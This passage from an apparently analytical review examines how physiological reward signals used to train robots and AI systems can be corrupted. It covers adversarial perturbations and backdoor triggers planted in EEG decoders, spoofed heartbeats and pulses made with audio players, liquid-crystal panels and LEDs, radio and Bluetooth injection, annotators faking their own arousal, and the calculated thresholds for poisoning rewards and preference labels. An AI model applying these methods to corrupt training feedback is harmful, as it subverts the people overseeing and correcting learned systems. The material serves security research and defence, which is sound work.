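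Using the same pattern on every channel is simpler but less effective, and left accuracy at 58% to 61%. Patterns with fewer channels and a shorter duration can be added anywhere in a trial, so timing matters less, but they become less effective as they shrink. The accuracy of a conventional decoder without a neural network barely changed, falling from 65% to 64%. The patterns were designed for neural networks, so this doesn't show that conventional decoders are safe.

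#### Square waves and altered filters

The simplest attack in the review by Wu and colleagues is Bian and colleagues' attack on flicker-based spellers. The attacker adds a square wave, which alternates between two values, at the frequency of the chosen character. The speller then selects that character almost 100% of the time, regardless of where in its cycle the wave starts. The attack works because these spellers detect a steady rhythm. A steady square wave is unlikely to give an attacker the same control over an ErrP decoder, which detects a brief waveform after an event.

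*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies a filter to the signal instead of adding a disturbance. The filter is a fixed table of weights, $W$, that changes the signal from $x$ to $Wx$, so each channel becomes a mixture of itself and small amounts of the others. The mixing uses only the voltages at one instant, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a trial starts or how it will continue.

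On the feedback task, the filter lowered the accuracy of the three neural networks from 70–74% to 49–51%, and that of a conventional decoder from 71% to 51%. A random filter lowered accuracy by at most about three points. The researchers searched for the gentlest filter that brought accuracy down to 50%, so a stronger filter might lower it further. In tests on new people, filters designed for one neural network lowered the accuracy of the other two to between 49% and 55%. The same paper also uses a filter as the trigger for a backdoor.

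The table compares these attacks by the four practical limits. The ratings are from Wu and colleagues, except in the last row, which applies the same criteria to the later filter attack.

| Attack | New calculation for each trial? | Different for each channel? | Needs the whole trial first? | Needs exact timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign (Zhang and Wu) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shifted score (Meng and colleagues, 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
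| Speller templates (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Universal patterns (Liu and colleagues) | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Square wave (Bian and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Altered filter (Meng and colleagues, 2024) | No | Yes | No | No |

The filter looks practical by these criteria, but they leave out that someone has to change the signal processing to add it. An attacker with that much access could perhaps change the decoder's output directly, but the filter would leave the decoder and its output code looking untouched.

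### Stored recordings and working devices

The EEG attacks in the table all used stored recordings, except possibly the square wave, whose testing the review doesn't describe in detail. Such tests show that the decoders are vulnerable, but not that anyone could carry out the attacks while a person is wearing the device. A live attacker would need access to the data and have to add the disturbance without noticeable delay. Like other replays, these tests also leave out the person's reactions.

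Attackers can access the signal in at least some cases. Wu and colleagues cite research in which an attacker intercepted and modified the Bluetooth data from a consumer EEG headset. An attacker could plausibly add a universal pattern at that point, but the experiments on universal patterns did not include this step. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, say there is concerningly little security research on brain-computer interfaces compared with the scale of the threats.

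An attack on training, however, may not need to happen live. Kim and colleagues' simulated arm, for instance, learned from stored recordings. An attacker with access to such files would have every complete trial, know its exact timing and have as long as needed to calculate a separate disturbance for each one, so the four limits would hardly matter. The early gradient-sign attack is the least practical against a live speller, but it would be one of the most useful against stored recordings because it can reverse individual readings.

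Several of the papers suggest that a computer program would struggle to detect these disturbances, but their evidence is mainly plots in which the original and altered signals look alike. The plots are good evidence that people looking at them would miss the changes, but much weaker evidence that software built to look for tampering would miss them.

### Heart recordings and specialists

Researchers have tested more directly whether people can detect such disturbances, using the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Standard gradient methods leave square steps in an ECG that no heart would produce, so Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) developed smooth disturbances in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They used these to attack a neural network that sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms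 and noise.

According to Wu and colleagues, citing the version published in 2020, the attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical activity, could not see the changes to the recordings.

*ECGadv* (2019) describes a similar test in which three cardiologists labelled 48 original and altered recordings in random order and gave every altered recording the same label as its original. They may still have seen something unusual. The paper suggests that they judged the rhythm from the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys, and that they may have taken small irregularities for instrument noise.

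The intervals between peaks also determine heart rate. An attack that doesn't change them can make a diagnostic network misread an ECG without changing the heart rate, so these ECG results provide little evidence about a heart-rate reward like the one in *PulseRide*.

### Skin conductance and pulse

Wu and colleagues found that almost all attacks on physiological signals targeted EEG or ECG. One exception they describe was an attack on a health-monitoring system that used ten vital signs, including blood oxygen and respiration. The attack made four classifiers much less accurate.

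The EEG results don't carry over directly to skin conductance or pulse height, because a system can use these measurements without a neural network. On the fixed anxiety scale in the spider experiment, someone with a resting level of 2 microsiemens would need an extra 1.8 microsiemens to score 1 point higher. Tiny changes couldn't produce that shift, so an attacker would need a large one, such as a false signal at the sensor. A neural network that estimated stress from the same skin conductance could still be vulnerable to tiny changes.

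McDuff and Kapoor's driving system contains a neural network that takes images as input, so an attacker could alter the images instead of the pulse recordings. McDuff and Kapoor didn't test such an attack, but researchers first found this weakness in image networks, so there is good reason to expect the attack to work.

### Emotion decoders and public EEG models

Wu and colleagues found no attacks on systems that recognise emotions, but they saw no reason why the attacks on other decoders wouldn't work there too. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) have since confirmed that such attacks work on emotion recognition from EEG. They studied foundation models, which are large networks trained on many EEG recordings and then adapted by other developers to their own tasks. Developers often publish the original network but keep the adapted decoder private.

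The attacker in this study can examine the public network but can't see or query the private decoder. They also have 20 labelled example windows for each class. The public network turns each window into a list of numbers, and the attack averages these lists to get a typical example, $p_c$, for each class $c$. A new window $x$, which the network turns into $z(x)$, receives the scores

$$s_c(x) = \cos(z(x), p_c),$$

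where the cosine is largest when the two lists point in the same direction. The attack converts these scores into probabilities and takes one gradient-sign step that makes the true class less likely. Before doing so, it rescales the lists so that features that vary widely within a single class don't dominate the comparison.

For the emotion test, 15 people watched negative, neutral and positive film clips. The decoders classified one second of EEG at a time, and guessing would score 33%. The table shows balanced accuracy when the developer retrained the whole public network and tested it on familiar people.

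| Public network | Original signal | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 86% | 71% | 45% |
| Neuro-GPT | 74% | 74% | 64% |
| CBraMod | 87% | 86% | 72% |

The attack reduced the performance of all three models by very different amounts. LaBraM lost 15 points from random noise alone, so part of its weakness does not depend on a carefully designed attack.

The average drop was 23 points across three tasks and three general-purpose networks. It was 32 points when developers kept the public network unchanged and trained only a final layer, but 14 points when they retrained everything.

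The attacker's 20 examples per class came from the same dataset as the private decoder's training data, though from different windows. Sharing a dataset probably made the attack easier. In a separate test on imagined movements, Cong and colleagues took the examples from one person in another dataset, recorded with different equipment, and the average drop was still 17 points.

This attack requires much less knowledge than the white-box attacks of 2019, but it would be no easier to carry out live. For each window, it needs the complete signal, the true label and a separate calculation. It is also untargeted, so it can make a positive reaction look like something else, but the attacker doesn't choose what.

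The result is relevant to the image-generation study by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, whose best satisfaction decoder was also a pretrained EEG network. Cong and colleagues did not test that decoder. If it has the same weakness, its developers couldn't protect it just by keeping the adapted version secret, because an attacker could use the public network and a few dozen labelled examples instead.

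## How can a false signal be fed in at the body or the sensor?

Someone can feed a sensor a fake signal or interfere with the equipment that carries a real one. The person being measured can also change what their own body does, which takes no equipment. Unlike computed disturbances, most of these methods require no knowledge of the decoder.

Most of the evidence on fake signals comes from biometric devices that identify people by heartbeat or brain activity. Security researchers use the terms "spoofing" and "presentation attack" for feeding such a device a fake signal. None of the spoofing experiments described here attacked a system learning from a reward. But an identification system is usually harder to fool, because the fake has to match one particular person, while a fake reward signal only has to look like it came from somebody calm or satisfied.

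### Replaying a heartbeat

The Nymi Band is a wristband that unlocks when its wearer's ECG matches a stored one. In *Broken Hearted*, Eberz, Patané and colleagues fed it a false ECG by playing ECG recordings into its electrodes as sound files. The band's makers had written that there was no known way to do this to such a system. An ECG is a weak, slowly changing voltage that an ordinary audio output can reproduce, and a suitable music player can cost less than $10.

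Eberz and colleagues recorded 41 people on several devices and attacked 21 of them. Recordings made with the band unlocked it for 17 of the 21 (81%). A real attacker is more likely to have a recording from another device, such as a photo of a hospital printout, and each device gives the heartbeat a slightly different shape. They therefore used the other participants' data to learn a conversion that replaces the measured value $x$ of each heartbeat feature, such as the height of a wave, with $ax + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the same for everyone. At least one of the recordings from other devices worked for 43% of people without the conversion and 62% with it.

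In separate tests on the band's software with eight people, neither artificial heartbeats built from textbook values nor heartbeats missing any one of the usual five waves ever succeeded. A heart-rate reward would be much easier to fake because it depends only on the time between beats. A textbook heartbeat played at the right speed would probably be enough.

Karimian, Woodard and Forte (2017), in *On the Vulnerability of ECG Verification to Online Presentation Attacks*, needed only one heartbeat from the victim, about a second of recording. They describe a heartbeat as the sum of five bell-shaped curves,

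$$z(\theta) = \sum_{i \in \{P, Q, R, S, T\}} \alpha_i \exp\left(-\frac{(\theta - \theta_i)^2}{2b_i^2}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the position within the beat and the letters are the standard names of the five waves. Each curve has a height $\alpha_i$, a position $\theta_i$ and a width $b_i$. The software compares the attacker's own heartbeat with the victim's and rescales the attacker's curves to match. If the victim's T wave is 1.5 times as tall, for example, the attacker's T curve grows by roughly half. The software then adds realistic noise, because a perfectly clean heartbeat would look suspicious.

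The attack was tested on recordings from 52 people, with each person tried as an attacker against every other, for a total of 2,652 combinations. A fast version designed for cheap hardware succeeded 97% of the time when the classifier used the heights and timing of the waves, and 92% of the time when it used the signal's overall repeating pattern.

These rates are higher than those for the Nymi Band, but they come from a simulation. All the recordings came from one database, so the attack didn't have to deal with large differences between devices. The paper also doesn't report how often the classifiers accepted an attacker's unaltered heartbeat, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the conversion.

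According to Wu and colleagues, Karimian later used a similar method against identification by PPG. More recently, in *Cross Signal Attacks Against Cardiovascular Authentication Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues generated fake ECG and PPG signals with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. They also extracted users' pulse signals from videos, which suggests an attacker may not need access to medical or fitness data.

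### Fooling a watch

*Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fool PPG sensors, which are optical, by altering the sensor's own light. A small liquid-crystal panel in front of the sensor becomes more or less transparent as its voltage changes, so the light comes back brighter and dimmer, much as it would from skin with blood pulsing through it. A flickering lamp is less likely to work, because about 82% of the commercial sensors counted in the paper can cancel outside light.

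The experiment used pulse recordings from 36 people. The fake pulses impersonated about 91% of these people within ten attempts, although a single attempt worked only about 60% of the time. Attempts to imitate either a healthy heart or atrial fibrillation succeeded 97% of the time. The panel had to be within 1 to 5 centimetres of the sensor, depending on the model.

The method also worked on finished products, including Apple and Huawei watches, a Samsung phone and a medical pulse oximeter. In the successful attacks, the false heart rate was within about 2% of the value the researchers chose. The watches' wrist-detection checks interrupted some attempts but didn't prevent the attack.

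Wang and colleagues include dishonest users among the possible attackers, such as a suspect who fakes heart-rate records as an alibi. These users own the device, have as much time as they like and don't need to hide their actions. A paid annotator working at home has the same advantages.

The experiments didn't test pulse height, which McDuff and Kapoor used as a driving reward. The cheap panel could also produce only a limited range of signals, but that might not matter much, because McDuff and Kapoor scaled pulse heights separately for each drive. Someone who faked the signal for an entire drive would therefore also set the scale.

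Skin conductance should be even easier to fake, though none of these studies tried it. An ordinary resistor can replace the skin between the two electrodes. A resistor of 100,000 ohms gives a steady reading of 10 microsiemens. On the fixed scale in the spider experiment, where 20 microsiemens counted as maximum anxiety, that would register as moderate anxiety that never changes. An adjustable resistor could vary the reading to imitate a person's reactions.

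### Measuring a pulse by camera

A camera can measure a pulse without touching the person. Blood absorbs some of the light that falls on the face, so the colour of the skin changes very slightly with each heartbeat. This is convenient for remote annotators because most already have a webcam.

Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, attacked remote pulse detection with a coloured LED. They tested four people, placing the LED just below the chin, outside the camera's view, and varying its light at target rates of 40, 120, 200 and 300 beats per minute. They then used the LED on a 3D-printed face mask, which has no pulse.

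The table gives results for three methods of extracting a pulse from video. RPNet is a neural network, while CHROM and POS combine the colour channels using fixed formulas. For live people, the attack counted as successful if the reading was closer to the target than to the true heart rate. For the mask, the reading had to be within 2 beats per minute of the target.

| Method | Average error without the LED (beats per minute) | Average error with the LED | Success on live people | Success on the mask |
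|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.9 | 30% | 100% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.7 | 6% | 75% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.8 | 93% | 99% |

The LED gave the mask a convincing pulse more easily than it replaced a real one, probably because the mask had no pulse of its own. On live people, the result depended mostly on the method used to measure the pulse. CHROM resisted the attack fairly well, partly because it filters out implausible heart rates. When the researchers removed that filter, its average error rose to 86 beats per minute. The target of 300 beats per minute is far outside the normal range, so the success rates for live people might have been higher with realistic targets. Distance also mattered, since in one test the attack began to work only after the researchers moved the LED closer to the face.

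A false pulse signal can affect more than heart-rate readings, because some systems treat a visible pulse as proof that a live person is in front of the camera. Researchers have also used the pulse to detect deepfakes, assuming that a synthetic face has no heartbeat. In 2025, Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues reported that this assumption no longer holds. When software puts one person's face onto a video of another, the subtle colour changes caused by the second person's pulse can survive, and the deepfake then shows that person's heartbeat.

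A remote annotator could appear on camera with someone else's face and still pass a simple pulse check. If the deepfake is live, the pulse belongs to a real person who may be watching the task, so the reward would reflect a real reaction, but from someone other than the expected annotator. If the deepfake is made from an old recording, the pulse is unrelated to the task, but a check that only detects a heartbeat would still accept it.

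### Radio, Bluetooth and tampered headsets

EEG is harder to fake at the sensor because a headset records several places on the scalp at once, but an attacker can search for a signal that works. *On the vulnerability of an EEG-based biometric system to hill-climbing attacks* (Maiorana, Hine and colleagues, 2013) studies an attacker who can see a score for how closely each attempt matches the victim's stored EEG. The attacker submits an artificial EEG template and uses its score to choose the next, until the system accepts one.

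This search needs the scores, but it doesn't need a recording of the victim or any knowledge of how the system works. A reward system that displays its live reward would give an attacker the same kind of information as the scores. Maiorana and colleagues generated templates, the digital summaries that the system compares, so an attacker would still need a way to get the false data into the system.

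One way to feed in a false signal is by radio. The wires of an EEG cap can act as antennas, and the amplifiers behind them must be very sensitive to pick up brain activity. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma used radio signals to inject false brain waves into EEG equipment without any access to its data. They believe this was the first remote hack of an EEG device at the physical level, and they warn that it could let an attacker take control of a brain-computer interface. Hei's group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette also injected signals into EEG recordings without touching the person, and caused the machine-learning models that received them to give wrong results.

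These results show that an attacker can add a false signal to an EEG, but controlling an ErrP-based reward would be harder. The attacker would have to time a brief waveform to the machine's action to fake an ErrP. They could hide a real ErrP only by cancelling it or drowning it out, and a researcher looking at the recording might notice the interference.

The range of such attacks matters in practice. Bagley and colleagues discuss a related technique, in which an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse or a brief power disruption to make a device skip instructions or security checks. It usually works only within centimetres to about a metre of the device. Basic equipment now costs less than a few hundred dollars.

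Intercepting Bluetooth traffic, as in the headset attack that Wu and colleagues cite, works from further away, typically anywhere in the same room. Consumer headsets are the obvious target, and *Privacy and security issues in Brain Computer Interface* (Sundararajan, 2017) examined one of them, the five-channel Emotiv Insight. Unlike a radio signal aimed at the wires, interception lets the attacker replace the recorded values, so the false EEG can be as detailed as they like.

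Attackers may also compromise a headset before anyone wears it. Bagley and colleagues describe attackers who alter a device's circuits during manufacture, replace its built-in software, or swap it for an identical-looking counterfeit. Altered built-in software can survive a factory reset. A company that posts headsets to hundreds of annotators would have to protect many deliveries, though tampering on this scale takes far more effort than most of the other attacks described here.

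### People who change their own signals

The best evidence that people can change their own readings comes from research on lie detectors. In a common type of test, an examiner records sweating, breathing and cardiovascular activity, and compares reactions to questions about a crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. A guilty person can pass by reacting more strongly to the other questions.

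In a 1994 polygraph experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher, 80 "guilty" participants learned to use countermeasures during the comparison questions. Some bit their tongue or pressed their toes to the floor, and others counted backwards in sevens. About half of them beat the test. The mental method worked as well as the physical ones, and both were difficult to detect. The effects were strongest in the cardiovascular measures, which is a particular concern for rewards based on the heart or pulse.

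These participants only had to add arousal at moments they chose. Removing it is probably harder, since someone startled by a near miss can't decide to keep their pulse steady. But adding arousal is enough to control the label on a preference pair. If software labels the output with the calmer reaction as "preferred", an annotator can make either output lose by counting backwards in sevens while looking at it.

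Biofeedback training, in which people watch a live display of their own signals, can teach them to lower their arousal as well as raise it. For example, breathing slowly, at about six breaths a minute, makes the heart rate rise and fall more with each breath. People differ in how well they learn this control, and it is usually gradual, so it works better on slow measures than on split-second reactions. Any system that shows annotators their own live reward gives them biofeedback, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

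It is less clear whether people can produce or suppress an ErrP at will, and none of the training experiments described earlier asked them to try. People can deliberately produce a P3, the surprise response behind the braking-driver reward. Some lie-detection tests look for a P3 when a suspect sees a detail that only the culprit would recognise. In a 2004 experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, participants made secret responses to irrelevant items, such as wiggling a toe, which gave those items a meaning and made them trigger a P3 too. One version of the test caught 82% of guilty participants who didn't use this trick and only 18% of those who did.

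An annotator may not need to fake an ErrP. Iturrate and colleagues' grid world showed that the response depends on the goal the person has in mind. If an annotator privately decides that the robot should go to the wrong target, correct moves will look like errors and may produce genuine ErrPs, which a check for fake signals would not catch.

Suppressing the response to every action is easier than suppressing it selectively. ErrPs shrink when attention drops, so an annotator who wants every action to earn a high reward can think about something else. Blinking or clenching the jaw at the right moment can also swamp the EEG with electrical activity, although filtering removes some of it and the effect on the decoder would be hard to predict.

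Most bad readings from annotators will probably come from inattention rather than deliberate manipulation. Someone paid for each hour of wearing a headset may watch a film on another screen. If the reward is $1 - p$, the system treats the absence of ErrPs as approval. If the reward is based on pulse or skin conductance, the system learns from the annotator's reactions to the film, so a frightening scene could lower the score of whatever the robot is doing at the time.

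### Laboratories and remote annotators

Eberz and colleagues point out that biometric systems are vulnerable to fake signals when nobody supervises the people using the sensor. In a supervised laboratory, a researcher attaches the electrodes, watches the participant and would notice a music player or liquid-crystal panel being used to fake a signal. Wired equipment also has no Bluetooth link to attack. A radio attack would be harder to see, but an outsider would need specialist equipment, good timing and a strong reason to target that session.

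Supervision is much less effective at preventing false signals that come from the measured person. A researcher can see whether a participant is looking at the screen but not whether they are counting backwards or have adopted a different goal. Most participants in a study have no reason to want a particular result, so boredom is a more realistic problem than deliberate manipulation. That would change if participants had a stake in the outcome, as employees would if their reactions trained a robot that might replace them.

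Remote annotators with consumer devices could use nearly all of these methods, and some simpler ones, such as running up the stairs before a session to raise their heart rate or putting the watch on someone else. Faking a signal with special equipment makes sense only if the pay is high enough or if one device can work for many accounts. If a company pays by the hour for wearing a sensor, one person could use such a device to run several fake annotators at once and collect pay for each.

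## How does a corrupted reading change what the system learns?

A corrupted reading changes what a system learns only if it changes which action earns the most reward. A decoder's random errors usually only slow learning, whereas errors that favour a particular action can teach the system to prefer it. Researchers have shown how to corrupt EEG decoders during training and have explained in theory how false rewards change a policy. But nobody appears to have published an attack that manipulates the signals from a person's body and shows the effect on a trained system's behaviour.

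### From false readings to a wrong choice

Suppose that the robot arm can reach for the cup in two ways, a right one that clears the vase and a wrong one that nearly hits it. The decoder flags an error with probability $a$ after the wrong movement and $b$ after the right one, and each flag subtracts 1 point from the reward. The average reward is then $-a$ for the wrong movement and $-b$ for the right one, a difference of $a - b$ in favor of the right movement. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, the decoder misreads three windows in ten, but the right movement's average reward is still 0.4 points higher.

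Noise makes that lead harder to detect. If the arm tries each movement $n$ times, the expected lead equals $k$ standard errors when

$$n = k^2\,\frac{a(1-a) + b(1-b)}{(a-b)^2}.$$

The numerator barely changes between weak decoders, so the number of tries grows roughly as $1/(a-b)^2$. The arm needs about 11 tries of each movement for a lead of two standard errors. It would need about 198 of each if $a$ were 0.55 and $b$ were 0.45.

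Some real decoders are often wrong. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the EEG of people watching a simulated robot to help the robot learn to avoid obstacles. Their decoders were right between 55% and 75% of the time, depending on the person. They had first tested the method with a program that gave correct feedback at a chosen rate, and they report that it copes with low accuracy. This is good evidence that the method tolerates random errors, but it doesn't show that the method would tolerate an attacker's errors, which wouldn't be random.

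Even random errors can change which route the system learns when one route takes more steps than another. Suppose the arm can make ten right movements around the vase, or take a shortcut of four movements, two of them wrong. A perfect decoder would subtract 0 points for the long route and 2 for the shortcut. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, false alarms raise the average penalty for the long route to 3 points, while the shortcut's stays at 2, so the arm learns the shortcut. Centring the score on zero, as in $0.5 - p$, fixes this example because a right movement then earns points on average. But it also rewards the arm for taking more steps than it needs.

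Errors tied to a particular action are worse than errors that affect all actions equally, because they can change which action earns the most reward. If the safest movement is also fast and startling, the decoder might flag it as a mistake 75% of the time. A near miss flagged 70% of the time would then earn more. Extra data wouldn't correct this error and would only reinforce the system's preference for the near miss.

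### How much an attacker must control

Now suppose that an attacker controls a random share $f$ of the trials, knows which movement the arm made, and wants it to learn the near miss. If the attacker can only remove flags from the wrong movement, its flag rate falls to $(1-f)a$. The wrong movement wins once this drops below $b$, which requires

$$f > 1 - \frac{b}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, that is 57% of the trials. If the attacker can also add flags to the right movement, its flag rate rises to $(1-f)b + f$, and the requirement becomes

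$$f > \frac{a-b}{1 + a - b},$$

which is about 29%. The table gives both thresholds for other decoders.

| Flag rate, wrong movement ($a$) | Flag rate, right movement ($b$) | Share needed, removing flags only | Share needed, removing and adding flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 89% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 57% | 29% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 18% | 9% |

In the 29% case, the attacker needs to change only about 20% of all readings, because the decoder already gives the desired reading in three out of ten of the trials the attacker controls. This is less than the 30% of windows that the decoder misreads by accident, but the attacker's false readings do more damage because they all push the system towards the same movement.

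An attacker therefore needs to alter fewer readings to subvert a weak decoder in a session of fixed length. Of the 1,000 feedback labels Akinola and colleagues used, an attacker would need to control about 286 with the decoder in the example and about 91 with the weakest decoder in the table. But the system also needs many more trials to learn anything from a weak decoder, so the total number of readings to alter may not be smaller.

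Someone who can add reactions but not suppress them, like the polygraph participants who bit their tongues, needs a share of trials equal to $(a-b)/(1-b)$, which is also 57% in the example. Being able to push the signal in both directions therefore halves the share an attacker needs.

A reward for the task itself limits the damage. In the formula from *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, the brain feedback for two movements can differ by at most the weight $\alpha$. With a weight of 0.3, even someone with complete control of the EEG couldn't outweigh a difference of more than 0.3 between the two movements' task rewards. The limit gives little protection when the task reward is sparse, because most movements then earn the same task reward and the brain feedback decides between them.

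### Attackers who respond to the learner

The 29% figure assumes that the attacker controls a fixed share of trials. An attacker who can choose when to step in needs to corrupt far fewer. They can leave the reward alone when the arm makes the wrong movement and make the decoder flag every correct one. The wrong movement still earns −0.7 on average, but the correct one now earns −1. The arm gradually stops making the correct movement, so the attacker steps in less often. If the arm keeps choosing at random in 10% of trials, about half of those choices will be correct, and the attacker has to step in on about 5% of trials. If the arm explores less as it learns, that share falls towards zero.

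This attack works whenever $a$ is less than 1. With a perfect decoder, the wrong movement loses a full point every time, so the attacker can't make the right one score lower. They would also have to remove flags from the wrong movement for as long as the arm was learning.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows in general which tasks allow an attack of this kind with only a small total change to the rewards. The attacker sees every situation, action and reward, and can replace the reward before the learner receives it. The total change counts as small if it grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

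To find out whether a cheap attack exists, they search for a set of false rewards that would make the attacker's chosen policy, $\pi^\dagger$, the best one. The false rewards must satisfy

$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \geq Q(s, a') + \varepsilon$$

in every situation $s$ that the chosen policy reaches and for every other action $a'$. Here $Q$ is the long-run reward for taking an action under the false rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin of victory. The rewards for following the chosen policy have to stay as they are, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner obeys. There is also a limit on the size of the false rewards. A cheap attack exists exactly when the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is above zero.

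The proof covers tasks in which rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are weighted sums of known features. Some of these tasks resist attack even when the learner has no defence. Suppose reward is a linear function of speed, and the learner chooses between a slow movement, a fast one and one at the speed halfway between them. The medium movement's reward is always the average of the other two, so no false rewards of that form can make it the best of the three. An attacker could therefore push the learner towards the slow or fast movement, but not towards the medium one.

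Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested standard simulated tasks by approximating them in this form. The tasks their method classed as robust were markedly harder to poison than those it classed as vulnerable. They warn that the prediction applies to the approximation and may not hold for the original task. A robot arm learning from camera images differs greatly from a task described by a short list of known features, so a designer shouldn't treat such a test as proof of safety.

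In live training, the measured person is well placed to carry out this attack because they see each movement before their body responds to it. They can't set the reward to an exact value, but in the example they only have to produce a flag after more than 70% of the right movements, because the wrong movement already draws flags at that rate. An intruder on the training computer could do the same more reliably. Someone who tampers with recordings before publishing them can't respond to the learner, so the fixed-share thresholds are a better guide to what they can do.

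### Planting a backdoor in the decoder

An attacker can also corrupt the decoder before anyone uses it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), like most of the EEG work, takes its rewards from a decoder trained in advance. Poisoned calibration data would therefore affect every reward the decoder later produced. A backdoor is especially hard to notice because the decoder works normally until the trigger appears.

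Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, used a train of short pulses as the trigger, with each pulse lasting 20 milliseconds and repeating every 200. They tested it on three kinds of EEG and adjusted the pulses' height for each. For the recordings of responses to good and bad feedback that Zhang and Wu had used for their evasion attack, the height was 10% to 30% of the EEG's standard deviation.

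In each run, the researchers took windows from one person, added the pulse, labelled them all "good feedback" and mixed them into the training data from 14 other people. There were about 137 poisoned windows and 2,750 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 5%. The attacker needed to know the format of the training data but didn't need to see the data. They then tested the decoder on someone whose data it had not trained on. Its accuracy on clean windows hardly changed, but it tended to classify bad feedback as good when the pulse was present. In a reward system, this would remove error flags.

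The success rate is the share of triggered windows that the decoder assigns to the attacker's chosen class. On the feedback recordings, a poisoning rate of 4% gave an average success rate of about 60%. On recordings of the P3, the surprise response, a poisoning rate of 1% gave about 80%.

A backdoor that succeeds 60% of the time wouldn't reverse the choice in the cup example, because the decoder would still flag 40% of the triggered near misses, compared with 30% of the right movements. To reverse it, a backdoor that only removes flags has to succeed more than $1 - b$ of the time, or 70% here, even if the attacker triggers it on every wrong movement.

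Meng and colleagues also planted two backdoors at once, using the pulse for "good feedback" and a sine wave for "bad feedback", which would let an attacker add flags as well as remove them. If both worked 60% of the time and the attacker triggered them on every trial, the near miss would be flagged 40% of the time and the right movement 60%. The attacker would need to trigger them on more than two thirds of trials to reverse the choice.

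The pulse is easier to use than most evasion attacks. It doesn't need exact timing, and it still worked when Meng and colleagues added it to only 10% to 30% of the electrodes. Its height during the attack didn't have to match its height in the poisoned data. Wu and colleagues considered it the most practical attack on brain-computer interfaces at the time. But Meng and colleagues added the pulse digitally to stored recordings. They suggested creating it with electromagnetic interference near the electrodes, but left that to future work.

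#### Recordings from other people

Developers often train a decoder on other people's recordings to shorten calibration for a new user. An attacker can easily exploit this by publishing a poisoned dataset and waiting for someone to download it. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose which windows to poison. Its best methods pick windows that a decoder confidently classifies as bad feedback and that differ from one another. Relabelling these as good feedback trains the new decoder to follow the pulse over even the clearest brain response.

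The table gives success rates on the feedback recordings with 5% of the data poisoned. The last column gives the rates after the researchers retrained the decoders on labelled windows making up a fifth of the new user's data.

| Decoder | Randomly chosen windows | Carefully chosen windows | Carefully chosen, after retraining on the new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 78% | 94% | 80% |
| DeepCNN | 76% | 92% | 73% |
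| ShallowCNN | 38% | 77% | 60% |

Careful selection made the biggest difference for ShallowCNN and less for the other two networks, which were already easy to poison. All three lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy on clean windows, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. Retraining on the new user helped, but two of the three decoders stayed above the 70% needed in the cup example.

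These results come from a much larger trigger than the one in the 2023 study, so a person checking the recordings would be more likely to notice it. On the feedback recordings, the pulse was as high as the EEG's standard deviation and lasted 200 milliseconds. The backdoor also did badly when the new user performed a partly different task. On imagined movements, the attack on EEGNet succeeded only 20% to 29% of the time, even with 20% of the data poisoned. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the software used to match the two tasks distorted the trigger.

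#### Triggers without a pulse

In a 2024 study, Meng and colleagues used a filter as the trigger instead of an added waveform, so the decoder responds to a slight mixing of the channels. With 5% of the feedback data poisoned, the three neural networks gave the attacker's answer for 92% to 97% of triggered windows from new people. When the researchers trained and tested each decoder on the same person, the attack succeeded on only 41% to 81% of triggered windows. One likely reason is that each person has just 340 windows, so 5% is at most 17 poisoned examples.

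*Professor X* (2024) plants a separate trigger for each class and leaves the labels of the poisoned windows correct, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Its method also learns which electrodes and frequencies to alter for each trigger.

A personal calibration session is so small that tampering with very little of it could be enough. Akinola and colleagues collected about 600 windows per person and trained on 80% of them. Poisoning 5% of that training data would mean altering 24 windows, or 36 seconds of recording at one robot movement every 1.5 seconds. But the weaker results for single-person decoders suggest that an attacker might need to poison a higher percentage of such a small dataset.

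### Poisoning preference labels

Random and deliberate errors also affect preference pairs differently. Suppose people prefer output A to output B in 80% of comparisons. A reward model of the kind Christiano and colleagues introduced would score A about 1.39 points higher than B. If an EEG decoder then misreads 20% of these choices at random, A is labeled as preferred in only 68% of comparisons, and the model still scores A higher, but by only about 0.75 points.

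An attacker who controls a share $f$ of the labels and always chooses B can reverse the order. If A wins a share $q$ of the untouched labels, this requires

$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

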